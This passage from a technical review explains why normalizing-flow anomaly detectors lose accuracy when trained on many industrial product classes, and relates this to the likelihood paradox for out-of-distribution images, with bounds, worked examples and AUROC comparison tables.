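| Mean log-determinant per dimension | Levels off | Keeps rising and accounts for nearly all of the fall in loss |
| Spread of the log-determinant among normal images of one category | Small compared with the score gap between normal and defective images | Grows from epoch to epoch |
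| Share of s values at the clamp | Low and stable | Keeps rising |
| AUROC of the latent norm and of the full likelihood, if some defects are available | Both stable | The likelihood's AUROC falls while the norm's holds |
| Error after running the flow forwards and backwards | Close to rounding error | Grows, or becomes infinite |

Logs should also include the number of undefined scores. *BUSSARD* (2026), a flow-based detector of unusual relationships between objects in a scene, replaces every undefined or infinite score with the maximum observed anomaly score. This keeps the detector running but can hide a numerical failure if the replacements aren't counted.

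Before training, an engineer can compute the eigenvalues of the features' covariance matrix, which measure how much the data vary along each independent direction. Values near zero mark the directions where s can grow. This check detects flat structure but not curved surfaces. For a trained flow, Kamkari and colleagues estimate the local intrinsic dimension, roughly the number of directions in which the model's density spreads out around an input. They accept an input as familiar only if both its likelihood and its local dimension are high.

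## What several classes add when the latent distribution is a single Gaussian

Nearly constant feature directions affect a flow whether it is trained on one product or 15, so they don't explain why shared training does more harm. Pooling products also changes the shape of the data. The features of bottles, screws and carpets form separate clusters, and the flow has to map them all to one Gaussian. Yao and colleagues and Zhou and colleagues attribute the loss of accuracy to this mismatch. How much accuracy the flow should lose depends on whether it learns the true density of the pooled data or a poor approximation of it.

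### What a perfect density model would lose

Suppose the training data contain K products in equal numbers, and let p_k be the density of normal features of product k. The pooled data have the density

p(x) = (1/K) * [p_1(x) + … + p_K(x)].

No term in the sum is negative, so p(x) is at least p_k(x)/K. A normal example of product k therefore scores at most log K nats lower than it would under a perfect model of product k alone. That is 2.7 nats for 15 products and 3.7 for 40. If the products have unequal shares, the difference is at most log(1/share), or 4.1 nats for the smallest MVTec AD category, which supplies 60 of the 3,629 training images. This bound follows from the definition of a mixture, though the papers on multi-class flows discussed here don't derive it.

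The log-likelihood of a defective example of product k also drops by log K, unless other products add density at the same point, so the gap between it and the normal examples usually stays the same. The defect can pass as normal only if its features would be normal for another product. For example, a patch of bare metal could be a defect on a painted part but ordinary on a metal nut. Detectors that score each location separately are more likely to make this mistake, because one patch may not be enough to identify the product.

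A loss of 2.7 nats is small compared with the ordinary variation in scores. With 768 latent elements, the squared-norm term alone has a standard deviation of about 20 nats among normal inputs. *Understanding the Limitations of Conditional Generative Models* (Fetaya, Jacobsen et al., 2019) makes the same comparison for labelled photographs. A model that guesses labels at random loses log K per image, while the image's log-likelihood is in the thousands. *Conditional Image Generation with PixelCNN Decoders* (2016) estimates that a label from 1,000 ImageNet classes provides about 0.003 bits for each of the 3,072 values in a small colour image, and reports that giving the model the label made little difference to its likelihood.

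Pooling classes can even help. *Multi-Class Anomaly Detection* (2021) tested two non-flow detectors, DROCC and Deep SVDD, on a task where several whole categories count as normal. A single detector trained on all of those categories did better than a set of separate detectors used together. This task is easier for a shared model than defect detection, because the anomalies are other kinds of objects.

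Having many classes would therefore hardly affect a perfect density model, so the failure must come mainly from the approximation that the flow learns. Autoencoders show a similar weakness. *Toward Multi-class Anomaly Detection* (2024) trained them on simple artificial data with two classes and found that the classes interfered with each other. A more complex network reduced the interference but made the boundaries around the normal data more ragged.

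### Two classes pooled into one feature

The simplest bad approximation is to fit one Gaussian to all the classes together. Suppose a feature has mean +2 in class A and −2 in class B, with a standard deviation of 0.2 in each, and the classes are equally common. The pooled feature has mean 0 and variance 4 + 0.04, so its standard deviation is 2.01. A flow that applies the same scale and shift to every input does best by dividing the feature by 2.01.

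The table compares this class-blind map with two better models. The exact pooled density doesn't use the object's class. The class-aware map subtracts the centre of the object's class and multiplies the remainder by five. The last three columns give log-likelihoods for a class-A object.

| Model | Mean log-likelihood of normal inputs | Value +2 (normal) | Value −2 (defect) | Value 0 (defect) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
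| Class-blind map | −2.12 | −2.11 | −2.11 | −1.62 |
| Exact pooled density | −0.50 | 0.00 | 0.00 | −49.3 |
| Class-aware map | 0.19 | 0.69 | −199.3 | −49.3 |

The class-blind map gives a class-A object with the value −2 the same score as a normal object. It gives the value 0, which neither class takes, a higher score than any normal value near +2 or −2. The class-aware map scores the first defect 200 nats below a normal object and the second 50 nats below.

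The exact pooled density also misses the first defect, because −2 is a normal value for class B. Detecting this defect requires information about the object's class, which the flow can often get from the object's other features.

### Maximum likelihood rewards telling classes apart

A model with a single Gaussian as its target gains likelihood by distinguishing the classes, even though the target is the same for every class. In the example, the class-aware map sends both classes to the same standard Gaussian, yet its mean log-likelihood is 2.3 nats higher than that of the class-blind map. Yao and colleagues argue, in contrast, that such a model has no need to distinguish the classes.

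A coupling layer can learn such a map if x1 reveals the class. For the feature in the example, the layer would set s = 1.61 for both classes, t = −10 for class A and t = +10 for class B. An ordinary object of either class then gets a latent value near 0, and a class-A object with the value −2 gets −20. With 100 such channels and another that reveals the class, the class-aware flow would gain about 230 nats. Giving the flow the label would add at most 0.7 nats, since the features already reveal the class.

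The size of the reward depends on how much the classes differ. Fetaya and colleagues trained versions of Glow with one latent Gaussian per class and classified test images by likelihood. Trained by likelihood alone, the model classified 96.9% of MNIST digits correctly but only 56.8% of CIFAR-10 photographs. Adding a classification loss raised the CIFAR-10 figure to 83.2% but made the likelihood slightly worse. Fetaya and colleagues attribute the gap between the datasets to how much the class determines about an image. Most pixels of a digit are predictable once the digit is known, but photographs of cats vary in many ways that the label doesn't determine. Images of industrial products are probably more like the digits in this respect, and Yao and colleagues expect that a simple clustering algorithm could sort them by product.

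### Contraction from pooled variance

A flow that does not distinguish the classes contracts the directions along which they differ. In the example, the class-blind map halves the feature, while the class-aware map multiplies it by five. A shift of 1 away from a class centre is five standard deviations for that class and should lower the log-likelihood by 12.5 nats. Under the class-blind map, a shift from 2 to 3 lowers it by 0.6 nats, and a shift from 2 to 1 raises it by 0.4.

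The account in which coupling layers shrink their input is partly correct. The contraction hides defects and comes from having several classes. But it is limited, because s settles at −0.70, where the pooled latent value has variance 1. It also results from a failure to fit the data, which leaves the flow 1.6 nats short of the exact pooled density.

Differences between class centres can widen the pooled distribution in only some directions, because the centres of 15 classes span at most 14 of the several hundred dimensions in a feature vector. Differences in spread can affect all of them. Suppose a feature has the same mean on tiles and carpets, but a standard deviation of 0.1 on tiles and 1 on carpets. If the two classes are pooled in equal numbers, the standard deviation is 0.71. A defect that moves a tile's feature 0.5 from the mean should lower its log-likelihood by 12.5 nats, but a flow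 using the pooled standard deviation lowers it by only 0.25.

PaDiM tests this idea without a flow, because its plain Gaussian is the density a class-blind affine map would produce. When Yao and colleagues trained it on all 15 MVTec AD categories together, its image-level AUROC fell from 93.3% to 68.8% on pills, from 92.7% to 70.9% on cables and from 85.8% to 56.9% on screws. On leather it fell only from 100% to 99.9%, and on wood from 99.2% to 98.4%. Pooled variance alone can greatly reduce AUROC, though not for every product.

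Pooled variance probably isn't the whole explanation for flows. On the union of 40 classes, FastFlow and CFLOW-AD both scored more than 20 points below PaDiM, although a flow can represent everything a plain Gaussian can. A flow should also learn to tell the classes apart as training proceeds, so if pooled variance were the cause, detection should start out poor and improve. FastFlow instead did well at first and then deteriorated, which fits a growing log-determinant better.

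Features can also form clusters within a single product. Kim, Baik and Kim (2023) argue in *SANFlow* that features from different locations in one product follow different distributions, so forcing them into a single Gaussian makes learning harder. They trained a small network to predict a separate latent variance for each location. The network gave low variances to simple regions such as backgrounds and higher ones to complex regions. A model of one product therefore has to fit more than one kind of feature, and a model of 15 products has to fit many more than 15.

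### Why a flow cannot tear a Gaussian into clusters

Identifying the class solves most, but not all, of the problem. The flow uses x1 to identify the class when it transforms x2, but x1 still forms separate clusters, and a later layer has to make x1 Gaussian too. If the first layer has removed all class information from x2, the later layer can't use x2 to identify the class. Some direction always remains in which the flow has to fit several clusters to one Gaussian.

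A flow is a continuous map with a continuous inverse, so it can stretch and bend a region but can't split it in two. A Gaussian is a single connected mass, while the features of several products may lie in separate regions with almost nothing between them.

In *Relaxing Bijectivity Constraints with Continuously Indexed Normalising Flows*, Cornish, Caterini and colleagues (2019) proved that if the data occupy separate regions and the base distribution occupies one, a sequence of flows can approach the data distribution only if their bi-Lipschitz constants grow without limit. A flow's bi-Lipschitz constant is the largest factor by which it stretches or shrinks the distance between any two points. They also proved that a good approximation requires a large constant when the data are nearly separate.

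The example with two classes shows how large. In one dimension, the slope of the map from latent value to data equals the base density divided by the data density. Halfway between the two classes, the exact pooled density is about 4 × 10^−22, so the slope has to be about 10^21. Salmona, Desolneux and colleagues (2022), in *Can Push-forward Generative Models Fit Multimodal Distributions?*, proved a bound of this kind for any number of dimensions. To turn a standard Gaussian into an equal mixture of two Gaussians with standard deviation σ and centres a distance D apart, a map must somewhere have a slope of at least

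σ * exp(D²/(8σ²)).

With D = 4 and σ = 0.2, this gives the same 10^21. Doubling the distance between the classes would raise the exponent of e from 50 to 200.

No trained flow reaches such slopes. With the usual clamps, the scales can stretch an element by a factor of at most about 90,000, though the shift networks can add some steepness beyond that. Cornish and colleagues point out that most flows have no fixed limit on their bi-Lipschitz constant and can in principle fit separated clusters arbitrarily closely, though residual flows do have a limit. In Cornish and colleagues' plots, a residual flow with ten layers spread probability well outside the data, and one with 100 layers did better.

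Guards against exploding determinants, such as tighter clamps, therefore also make a flow less able to separate clusters. Cornish and colleagues describe this as a basic trade-off between stability and expressiveness.

### Bridges between the classes

A flow that can't stretch enough leaves a band of density between the clusters. *Resampling Base Distributions of Normalizing Flows* (Stimper, Schölkopf and Hernández-Lobato, 2021) fitted a Real NVP flow with eight coupling layers to a distribution with several separate peaks. In the trained density, thin filaments joined the peaks. The review *Variations and Relaxations of Normalizing Flows* (2023) calls this effect "smearing".

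Training does little to remove these bridges. Suppose the steepest slope that a flow can have in the two-class example is 100. The flow then maps a latent interval of width 0.028 around zero to the empty stretch from −1.4 to 1.4. This interval contains 1.1% of the Gaussian's probability, which the normal data lose. Their average log-likelihood drops by about 0.011 nats as a result, and a slope of 1,000 would recover only 0.010 nats. But the value 0 gets a log-likelihood of −5.5 instead of −49.3. In a flow with several hundred dimensions, ordinary variation among normal inputs would easily hide a drop of 5.5 nats.

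In *Amortized Inference of Multi-Modal Posteriors using Likelihood-Weighted Normalizing Flows*, Baruah (2025) trained Real NVP flows with a single Gaussian base on one, two and three separated clusters in the plane. The KL divergence from the true distribution rose from below 0.001 for one cluster to 0.014 for two and 0.029 for three. These values are small, yet samples from the flows trained on two and three clusters clearly showed bridges of probability between the clusters. On the three-cluster data, flows with different base distributions reached almost identical losses, although their bridges differed greatly. Baruah explains that maximum likelihood penalizes a model heavily for giving real data a low density but only weakly for putting some probability where there are no data.

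So the loss can seem acceptable while the density between classes is far too high. This bridge between classes harms defect detection only if defects lie on it, though. A scratched screw's features are probably much closer to those of undamaged screws than to those of bottles. Yao and colleagues consider the possibility that defects fall between the class centres, but they don't measure how many do.

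The number of classes also seems to matter too little. Issenhuth, Tanielian and colleagues (2022), in *Unveiling the Latent Space Geometry of Push-Forward Generative Models*, studied how well a map with a limited slope can turn one Gaussian into m separate clusters of equal weight. At least a share of

0.22 * (D/L) * √(log m)

of the samples must fall outside the clusters, where D is the smallest distance between cluster centres and L is the largest slope. With D and L fixed, this minimum doubles between 2 and 15 classes but rises by only 17% between 15 and 40. They also prove an upper limit on the share for the best possible map, which grows roughly as √(m log m) and less than doubles between 15 and 40 classes. Their experiments used generative adversarial networks, and their proof covers any continuous map from a Gaussian, including a flow. Growth this slow is hard to reconcile with the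 fall to near-chance accuracy on the union of 40 classes, unless the added classes lie much further apart or training goes wrong in another way.

Experiments on photographs show high density between classes but don't isolate its cause. Fetaya and colleagues gradually blended pairs of images from different classes and scored the blends with a flow that had one latent Gaussian per class. For MNIST, the likelihood dropped between the two digits. For CIFAR-10, the blends were slightly more likely on average than the real photographs, and the detection threshold caught none of them. Blending also smooths an image, which by itself tends to raise a flow's likelihood. When they placed MNIST digits on CIFAR-10 backgrounds, the model still recognised 98% of the digits but again gave the blends high likelihoods. The complex backgrounds seem to have caused the failure, rather than difficulty telling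 the classes apart.

### Invertible maps keep the classes distinct

Neither pooled variance nor bridges cause the flow to merge the classes. An invertible map sends different inputs to different latent vectors, and its inverse recovers x from z. The latent vector z therefore contains the same information about the class as x, except for any lost to rounding errors. Yao and colleagues use this fact in their appendix when they replace x with z in a calculation, and Zhou and colleagues call the transformation "lossless".

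"Similar latent representations" can therefore mean that the classes, or defects and normal examples, lie close together in latent space, where a score based on a single Gaussian doesn't separate them, but not that the flow has merged them. In the two-class example, the class-blind map sends the classes to +1 and −1, each with a standard deviation of 0.1. They are twenty standard deviations apart, so a simple classifier could tell them apart without error, yet the standard Gaussian has its highest density in the empty space between them.

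Even a flow that fits the Gaussian perfectly can keep its classes separate by giving each one its own part of latent space. Issenhuth and colleagues looked for the arrangement with the shortest borders, since samples near a border fall between classes. If the number of classes is at most one more than the number of dimensions, the best arrangement divides the space into equal cones that meet at the origin. With three classes, this looks like a three-bladed propeller, and a generative adversarial network trained on three classes of MNIST digits came close to it.

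If flows arrange their classes in the same way, the origin lies on the border of every class and belongs to none. A detector that scores by latent norm alone would rate a point there as the most normal possible input. Issenhuth and colleagues studied generative adversarial networks, so it is unknown whether flow-based detectors arrange their classes this way.

To separate these possibilities, one could train a flow on all 15 products, then train two small classifiers on its latent vectors, one to predict the product and one to tell defective from normal examples using some labelled defects. If both classifiers succeed while the likelihood fails to detect defects, the latent vectors still contain what a detector needs, and the problem is the score. If both fail but the same classifiers succeed on the original features, the flow has probably squeezed or scrambled the differences too much for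 a small network to use, or lost them to rounding errors.

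## The wider problem of likelihood and out-of-distribution inputs

In *Do Deep Generative Models Know What They Don't Know?* (2018), Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues reported a similar failure in flows trained directly on images, six years before Yao and colleagues described homogeneous mapping. A Glow model trained on CIFAR-10 gave higher likelihoods to SVHN's house numbers than to new CIFAR-10 images, although its training data contained no house numbers. Researchers have since proposed several explanations, some of which would apply even to a perfect density model. It isn't obvious that these explanations also cover a flow that misses defects after training on many products.

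### The 2018 result

Nalisnick and colleagues measured likelihood in bits per dimension, which is the negative log-likelihood in base 2 divided by the number of pixel values, so a lower figure means a more likely image. CIFAR-10 test images averaged 3.46 and SVHN images 2.39. Over the 3,072 values in each image, the difference comes to about 3,300 bits, or 2,290 nats. A Glow model trained on FashionMNIST clothing images gave new clothing images 2.96 bits per dimension and MNIST digits 1.83. In both cases the whole distribution of likelihoods shifted, so a few extreme images did not cause the difference.

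The effect runs in one direction, and a flow trained on SVHN did not assign higher likelihood to CIFAR-10 images. The CIFAR-10 flow assigned the highest likelihood to images of a single constant colour, at 0.59 bits per dimension. PixelCNN and variational autoencoders also assigned higher likelihood to the house numbers and the digits than to their training images, so the problem is not specific to flows.

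To find the cause, Nalisnick and colleagues split the flow's likelihood into its two terms. House numbers had a slightly lower latent density than photographs but a much larger log-determinant. Yet a Glow model with a constant determinant still assigned house numbers higher likelihood. Averaging the likelihoods of five separately trained flows changed almost nothing. The gap between the datasets was present throughout training, so stopping early would not have helped.

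Their own explanation is based on the two datasets' means and variances. They approximated the log-likelihood by a quadratic function and assumed that both datasets have the same mean. For a constant-determinant flow with a Gaussian base, the dataset with the smaller variance then gets the higher likelihood, whatever the flow's parameters. The pixel variance of SVHN is 11% to 21% smaller than that of CIFAR-10, depending on the colour channel, and the means are similar. They write that SVHN "sits inside of" CIFAR-10. When they made the images greyer to reduce their variance, the likelihood of both datasets rose. The approximation is crude and does not cover flows whose determinant varies.

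Raw likelihood still fails in 2026. Kim and Yoon measured an AUROC of 2.6% for CIFAR-10 against SVHN with a residual flow. Bomatter, Geary and Gouk (2026), in *The Signal in the Noise*, measured 10.5% with a continuous flow, a newer kind that moves points along a learned velocity field. Bhumika K, Vidhya S and Krishnan (2026), in *A Probabilistic Circuit-Induced Pseudo-Metric for Out-of-Distribution Detection*, still treat this "likelihood paradox" as a limit on likelihood scores and avoid it by testing a whole batch of inputs at once. Corrected scores now do much better on this pair of datasets, though not on all pairs.

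### A change of coordinates can reverse the ranking

Le Lan and Dinh (2020), in *Perfect Density Models Cannot Guarantee Anomaly Detection*, start from the fact that the same object can be represented in different ways. A photograph can be stored as raw pixels, a compressed file or a list of features. If an invertible map connects two representations, they carry the same information, so an ideal detector should flag the same objects in both. Density does not meet this requirement because the change-of-variables formula divides it by the map's local stretch factor.

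A one-dimensional case shows how far this can go. Let x follow N(0, 1), so that the density is 0.40 at x = 0 and 0.004 at x = 3. Now replace x with the integral of exp(−t²) from 0 to x. This map is smooth and invertible, and its slope is exp(−x²). In the new coordinate, the density of the point that was x is

0.40 * exp(−x²/2) / exp(−x²) = 0.40 * exp(x²/2).

The density is still 0.40 at x = 0, but it is about 36 at x = 3. The map compresses the tails so much that the density ranking is exactly reversed, and the rarest values have the highest density. Both densities are exact, so the reversal is not due to model error.

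Le Lan and Dinh show that the same freedom exists in any number of dimensions. Under weak assumptions, an invertible map can turn any distribution into a uniform one, in which every point has density 1, so density cannot be used to identify anomalies. Another construction changes only one coordinate and gives each point any density its designer chooses.

One reply is that people do not choose coordinates at random. Pixels and pretrained features are useful partly because similar objects have similar values. Le Lan and Dinh do not object to using such knowledge, but they ask researchers to state it explicitly. Their argument proves only that a correct density can be high for anomalies, not that pixels are a bad choice, and it does not explain why the errors favour simple images.

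The argument applies directly to the scores of flow-based detectors, because a flow is itself an invertible change of coordinates from features x to latent vectors z. The full likelihood is the model's density in feature coordinates, while the latent-only score of MSFlow or U-Flow ranks inputs by the same model's density in latent coordinates, and neither density is uniquely correct.

### The densest point is not a typical one

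A second argument is that the region of highest density in a high-dimensional distribution can contain almost no probability. Take a standard Gaussian in 768 dimensions, the size of DifferNet's feature vector. The squared norm of a random sample averages 768, with a standard deviation of 39, so nearly all samples lie close to a sphere of radius 27.7. The density is highest at the origin, where the log-density is 384 nats above that of an average sample. A detector that scores by density would therefore rate the origin as the most normal input, although samples from the Gaussian almost never fall near it.

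The typical set consists of the inputs whose log-density is close to the average log-density. In 2019, some of the researchers behind the original finding proposed a detector based on this idea, which flags an input if its log-likelihood is unusually low or high. It would flag house numbers because a flow trained on photographs gives them likelihoods that are too high.

Li, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, object that this test depends on an arbitrary choice of what to measure. In the Gaussian example, the origin looks atypical if one measures the norm, but typical if one measures the average of the 768 coordinates, which is close to 0 for nearly every sample. A vector whose coordinates all equal 1 has the typical norm, but the average of its coordinates is about 28 standard deviations from 0.

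The typicality test also depends on the choice of coordinates. In polar coordinates, the Gaussian's density at radius r is proportional to r^(d−1) * exp(−r²/2), which is zero at the origin and highest at a radius of 27.7. The difference between dense and typical points therefore largely disappears. Le Lan and Dinh point out that the test accepts every input after the map to a uniform distribution.

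It is also unclear whether the Gaussian picture describes real flows. It suggests that house numbers lie too close to the latent origin, but Nalisnick and colleagues found that house numbers had a slightly lower latent density than photographs. Osada and colleagues, however, found that simpler images lie closer to the origin, which supports the Gaussian picture.

### Why simple data get a higher average likelihood

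Caterini and Loaiza-Ganem (2021), in *Entropic Issues in Likelihood-Based OOD Detection*, explain the preference for simple images with a short identity. Let P be the distribution of the training data, Q that of the unfamiliar data and p the model's density. The entropy H(Q) is the average of −log q over samples from Q, where q is the density of Q, and it is larger for more varied data. Writing log p as log q minus log(q/p) and averaging over Q gives

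E_Q[log p] = −H(Q) − KL(Q‖p).

The same step for P gives E_P[log p] = −H(P) − KL(P‖p). Subtracting one from the other gives the average advantage of familiar data:

E_P[log p] − E_Q[log p] = KL(Q‖p) − KL(P‖p) + H(Q) − H(P).

If the model matches P exactly, KL(P‖p) is zero, and the advantage is negative whenever H(P) exceeds H(Q) by more than KL(Q‖p). Unfamiliar data can therefore have a higher average log-likelihood even under a perfect model.

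In the simplest case of the "sits inside of" situation, P is a standard Gaussian, the model p is exact, and Q is a Gaussian with the same mean and half the standard deviation. In each dimension, KL(Q‖p) is 0.32 nats and H(Q) − H(P) is −0.69 nats, so the average log-likelihood of the familiar data from P is 0.375 nats lower than that of data from Q. In 768 dimensions the difference is 288 nats.

Caterini and Loaiza-Ganem also bound how often an individual unfamiliar input has a higher likelihood than a familiar one, which the average difference alone does not determine. If the log-likelihood of unfamiliar data is higher by μ on average, and σ² is the sum of the two variances of the log-likelihood, then a random unfamiliar input has a higher likelihood than a random familiar one with probability at least 1 − σ²/μ². In the Gaussian example, μ is 288 and σ² is 408, so the probability is at least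 99.5%, and the AUROC is below 1%.

Nalisnick and colleagues' published figures allow a rough estimate of both parts of the identity. A flow trained on house numbers (SVHN) gave new house numbers 2.06 bits per dimension, which is the entropy of SVHN plus the flow's error. If every flow has about the same error in modeling the density of its own training data, these errors cancel.

| Quantity, in bits per dimension | CIFAR-10 flow, SVHN images | FashionMNIST flow, MNIST images |
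|---|---|---|
| Familiar test images | 3.46 | 2.96 |
| Unfamiliar images | 2.39 | 1.83 |
| Unfamiliar images under a flow trained on them | 2.06 | 1.26 |
| KL part of the advantage of familiar images | +0.33 | +0.57 |
| Entropy part | −1.41 | −1.70 |
| Total | −1.08 | −1.13 |

On this estimate, the CIFAR-10 flow does encode house numbers less efficiently than a flow trained on them would, by about 1,000 bits per image. But photographs vary so much more than house numbers that the difference in entropy is over four times as large and hides this inefficiency.

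The identity does not explain how a flow assigns a high density to a particular house-number image. Caterini and Loaiza-Ganem proposed no new detector and ran no experiments to measure the identity's two parts. They note that the identity does not apply directly when a model puts all its probability on a lower-dimensional surface, which may be one reason such models have done better at distinguishing FashionMNIST from MNIST.

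### Is the density at fault, or the estimate of it?

These three arguments apply even to a perfect model, whereas Zhang, Goldstein and Ranganath argued in *Understanding Failures in Out-of-Distribution Detection with Deep Generative Models* (2021) that the models are wrong. Caterini and Loaiza-Ganem summarise the paper as questioning whether unfamiliar data fall inside the region that the training distribution covers. In the Gaussian example, Q lies inside P, so P does produce such points, though extremely rarely. But if the distribution behind CIFAR-10 produces only animals and vehicles, it never produces pictures of house numbers.

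Caterini and Loaiza-Ganem concede that poor fit must be part of the problem. If the two distributions do not overlap and the model is perfect, KL(Q‖p) is infinite and the unfamiliar images get a log-likelihood of minus infinity, but real flows give them finite and often high likelihoods. The estimate in the table also points to poor fit, since the KL part is only a third of a bit per dimension in the trained flow and would be enormous in a perfect model.

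Li and colleagues found that better density models are often not better detectors, which suggests that estimation error is not the only problem. They fitted one Gaussian per class to the features of an ImageNet classifier, then gradually replaced the fitted covariance with an identity matrix. As they did so, the fit to normal data steadily worsened while the detection of unfamiliar images steadily improved. They also trained Real NVP flows of several sizes on celebrity faces and used them to detect CIFAR-10 images. The flows with the worst likelihoods were poor detectors, but beyond a certain point, flows with better likelihoods had lower AUROCs.

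These experiments show that a model's likelihood on normal data is a poor predictor of how well it detects anomalies. Yao and colleagues saw the same thing when FastFlow's AUROC fell along with its loss. The experiments do not refute the estimation argument, however, since the best of these models may still be far from the true density.

### What a finite training set leaves open

Maximum likelihood evaluates the density only at the training points, which does little to determine its values elsewhere. Kirichenko and colleagues consider any bounded density p, any finite training set D and any other finite set of inputs D′. They prove that for every number c, there is another density p′ that equals p at every point of D and is at least c at every point of D′.

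The proof moves probability around:

1. Draw a small ball around each training point. As the balls shrink, the probability that p assigns to them tends to zero, so one can choose them small enough to hold at most half of it.
2. Keep p unchanged inside these balls.
3. Take all the remaining probability, which is at least half, and spread it evenly over small regions around the points of D′ with a total volume of 1/(2c).
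4. The density in those regions is then at least ½ divided by 1/(2c), which is c.

Both densities have the same training loss, so minimizing the loss does not favor the good detector over the useless one. Which density the model learns depends on the architecture and the training procedure.

p′ gives zero density to new normal images, so a single held-out image would rule it out. But a far milder change has nearly the same effect. In a mixture of 99% a flow trained on CIFAR-10 and 1% a flow trained on house numbers, the log-likelihood of any photograph is at most 0.01 nats lower than under the CIFAR-10 flow alone, while that of the average house number is about 700 nats higher than Nalisnick and colleagues measured. No one would notice the loss on photographs, because the CIFAR-10 flow's log-likelihood already differs by about 170 nats between its training and test images.

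The proposition shows what could happen, but not what training will do. Kirichenko and colleagues explain that, for images, training produces coupling layers that predict pixels from neighbouring ones. The proposition explains why the loss does not prevent this.

### Corrected scores as tests of the explanations

Each explanation suggests a correction to the score, and the success of the correction is some evidence for the explanation. The typicality test follows from the argument about dense and typical regions. Likelihood ratios follow from the entropy identity. They subtract the log-likelihood under a reference model r, and since H(Q) appears in both averages, it cancels:

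E_Q[log p − log r] = KL(Q‖r) − KL(Q‖p).

A ratio of densities also keeps its value when the coordinates change, because the change divides both densities by the same stretch factor. For the reference model in the ratio, researchers have used a flow trained on millions of unrelated images or a model trained on randomly altered normal images. The complexity correction instead uses an ordinary image compressor such as PNG, which removes the likelihood advantage of simple images. The local intrinsic dimension that Kamkari and colleagues use identifies regions with high density but little probability. However, Bomatter and colleagues point out that estimating it requires the full Jacobian matrix, which takes too much computation for large modern flows.

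Kim and Yoon's method, SPEM, manipulates entropy directly. It compares a test image's features, taken from a network pretrained on ImageNet, with the stored features of the training images. It then adds Gaussian noise to the test image and scores the noisy image with the flow. Images that are less similar to their closest match receive more noise, which raises their entropy and lowers their likelihood.

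Signal in the Noise, a test by Bomatter and colleagues, detects anomalies without using the likelihood. It maps an image to its latent vector and checks whether the vector's thousands of elements look like independent draws from N(0, 1). The Anderson–Darling statistic measures how far the elements' distribution departs from a Gaussian. A second statistic measures how uneven their power spectrum is, which reveals correlations between elements. The test converts each statistic into a rank among normal images and uses the larger rank as the anomaly score. Because the ranks come from normal images alone, a user can set the false alarm rate in advance.

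The table gives AUROCs in percent for four pairs of datasets. The arrow points from the training data to the unfamiliar data.

| Study and score | CIFAR-10 → SVHN | CIFAR-10 → CelebA | CelebA → SVHN | SVHN → CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bomatter and colleagues: likelihood | 10.5 | 49.6 | 17.9 | 98.0 |
| Typicality | 79.0 | 42.1 | 65.6 | 95.4 |
| Complexity correction | 78.2 | 61.5 | 7.7 | 72.9 |
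| Signal in the Noise | 94.6 | 67.1 | 98.6 | 98.6 |
| Kim and Yoon: likelihood | 2.6 | 63.5 | 1.6 | 99.7 |
| Typicality | 88.7 | 36.3 | 94.9 | 99.4 |
| Complexity correction | 79.4 | 62.5 | 80.0 | 99.1 |
| Likelihood ratio | 85.1 | 70.2 | 44.6 | 96.4 |
| SPEM | 99.2 | 98.3 | 100.0 | 100.0 |
| Similarity to training features, no flow | 99.5 | 98.9 | 100.0 | 100.0 |

Typicality, complexity and likelihood ratios all help a great deal on CIFAR-10 against SVHN, the pair that made the problem well known, but their results on other pairs are uneven. Typicality also helps a lot on CelebA against SVHN, but it falls below chance on CIFAR-10 against CelebA, where the two likelihood distributions overlap and the CelebA images fall near the middle. The complexity correction scores 7.7% in one study and 80.0% in the other on the same pair of datasets with different flows, so its success depends heavily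 on the set-up. None of the three explanations behind these scores can fully account for the problem.

SPEM's near-perfect results come largely from the pretrained network. Similarity to the training features does at least as well without any flow, and Kim and Yoon do not claim that SPEM beats it. To test whether the flow adds anything, they replaced the real similarities with random ones that separate the datasets only moderately, at about 76%. SPEM then scored between 78% and 82%. All three tests used SVHN as the familiar data, where the plain likelihood already scores above 99%, so they provide little evidence about the cases in which likelihood fails.

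Kim and Yoon also tried a version that discards the image and gives the flow only noise of the chosen strength, and it matched SPEM. A flow's likelihood can evidently rank inputs by noise level even without an image, which supports the entropy account and also fits the pixel-prediction mechanism.

The latent test is more informative because it uses only the flow. It detects 94.6%, compared with 10.5% for the likelihood from the same flow, so the latent vectors hold information about unfamiliar images that is lost in the likelihood. Bomatter and colleagues also tested a CIFAR-10 flow on photographs with 19 kinds of corruption, such as blur, snow and compression. The average AUROC was 85%, compared with 59% for the likelihood and 69% for typicality. This test is closer to defect detection than tests on images from other datasets, because the object stays the same. The method is weak on images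 with large areas of constant background, which the flow failed to turn into Gaussian noise even in normal photographs. Many industrial photographs have such backgrounds.

### Does density answer the right question?

Li and colleagues argue that no correction to p(x) alone can be fully reliable. Detecting an anomaly means deciding whether x is more likely to come from some other distribution than from the training distribution. By Bayes' rule, the odds are proportional to p(x | OOD)/p(x). The numerator depends on what the unfamiliar data look like, and a model of normal data contains no information about that.

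In their one-dimensional example, normal data follow N(0, 1) and unfamiliar data follow N(2, 1). Scoring by the true density of the normal data flags values far from 0 on either side and gives an AUROC of about 86%. The best score is x itself, with an AUROC of about 92%, because unfamiliar values are mostly larger than normal ones. A Gaussian model of the normal data would approach this ranking only as its mean moved towards minus infinity, which would make its fit to the data arbitrarily bad.

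Most of their paper concerns classifiers rather than density models, but one of its findings matters for any detector built on frozen features. To see how well any score on those features could do, they trained a simple classifier on both normal and unfamiliar features. Even this classifier could not clearly separate some unfamiliar datasets from the normal data. When they chose the feature directions that best revealed a particular unfamiliar dataset, the AUROC of a distance-based detector rose by more than 10 points on average, but the directions that worked for one dataset made detection worse on others.

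The objection is correct in principle, but it matters less for defect detection than the title suggests. Engineers know that defects are generally small, local departures from a product that otherwise looks right. The near-perfect scores of single-product detectors show that a density on suitable features can distinguish such defects well enough.

### How house numbers differ from scratched screws

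In both failures, a flow gives high likelihood to inputs it should flag, but the two failures differ in nearly every other way.

| | Unfamiliar images | Defects under a multi-class flow |
|---|---|---|
| Input to the flow | Usually raw pixels | Features from a frozen network |
| Inputs to detect | Whole datasets of other things | Small flaws in familiar products |
| Typical result | Ranking reversed, with AUROCs of 2% to 18% on the worst pairs | Ranking lost, with AUROCs of 56% to 57% on 40 classes; reversed in a few categories for CS-Flow |
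| Training on one kind of object | Can still fail, as with faces against house numbers | Close to 100% on many products |
| Course of training | Present throughout | In the FastFlow run, detection was good and then deteriorated |
| Comparison that reveals the failure | Two datasets under one model | The same test images under two models |

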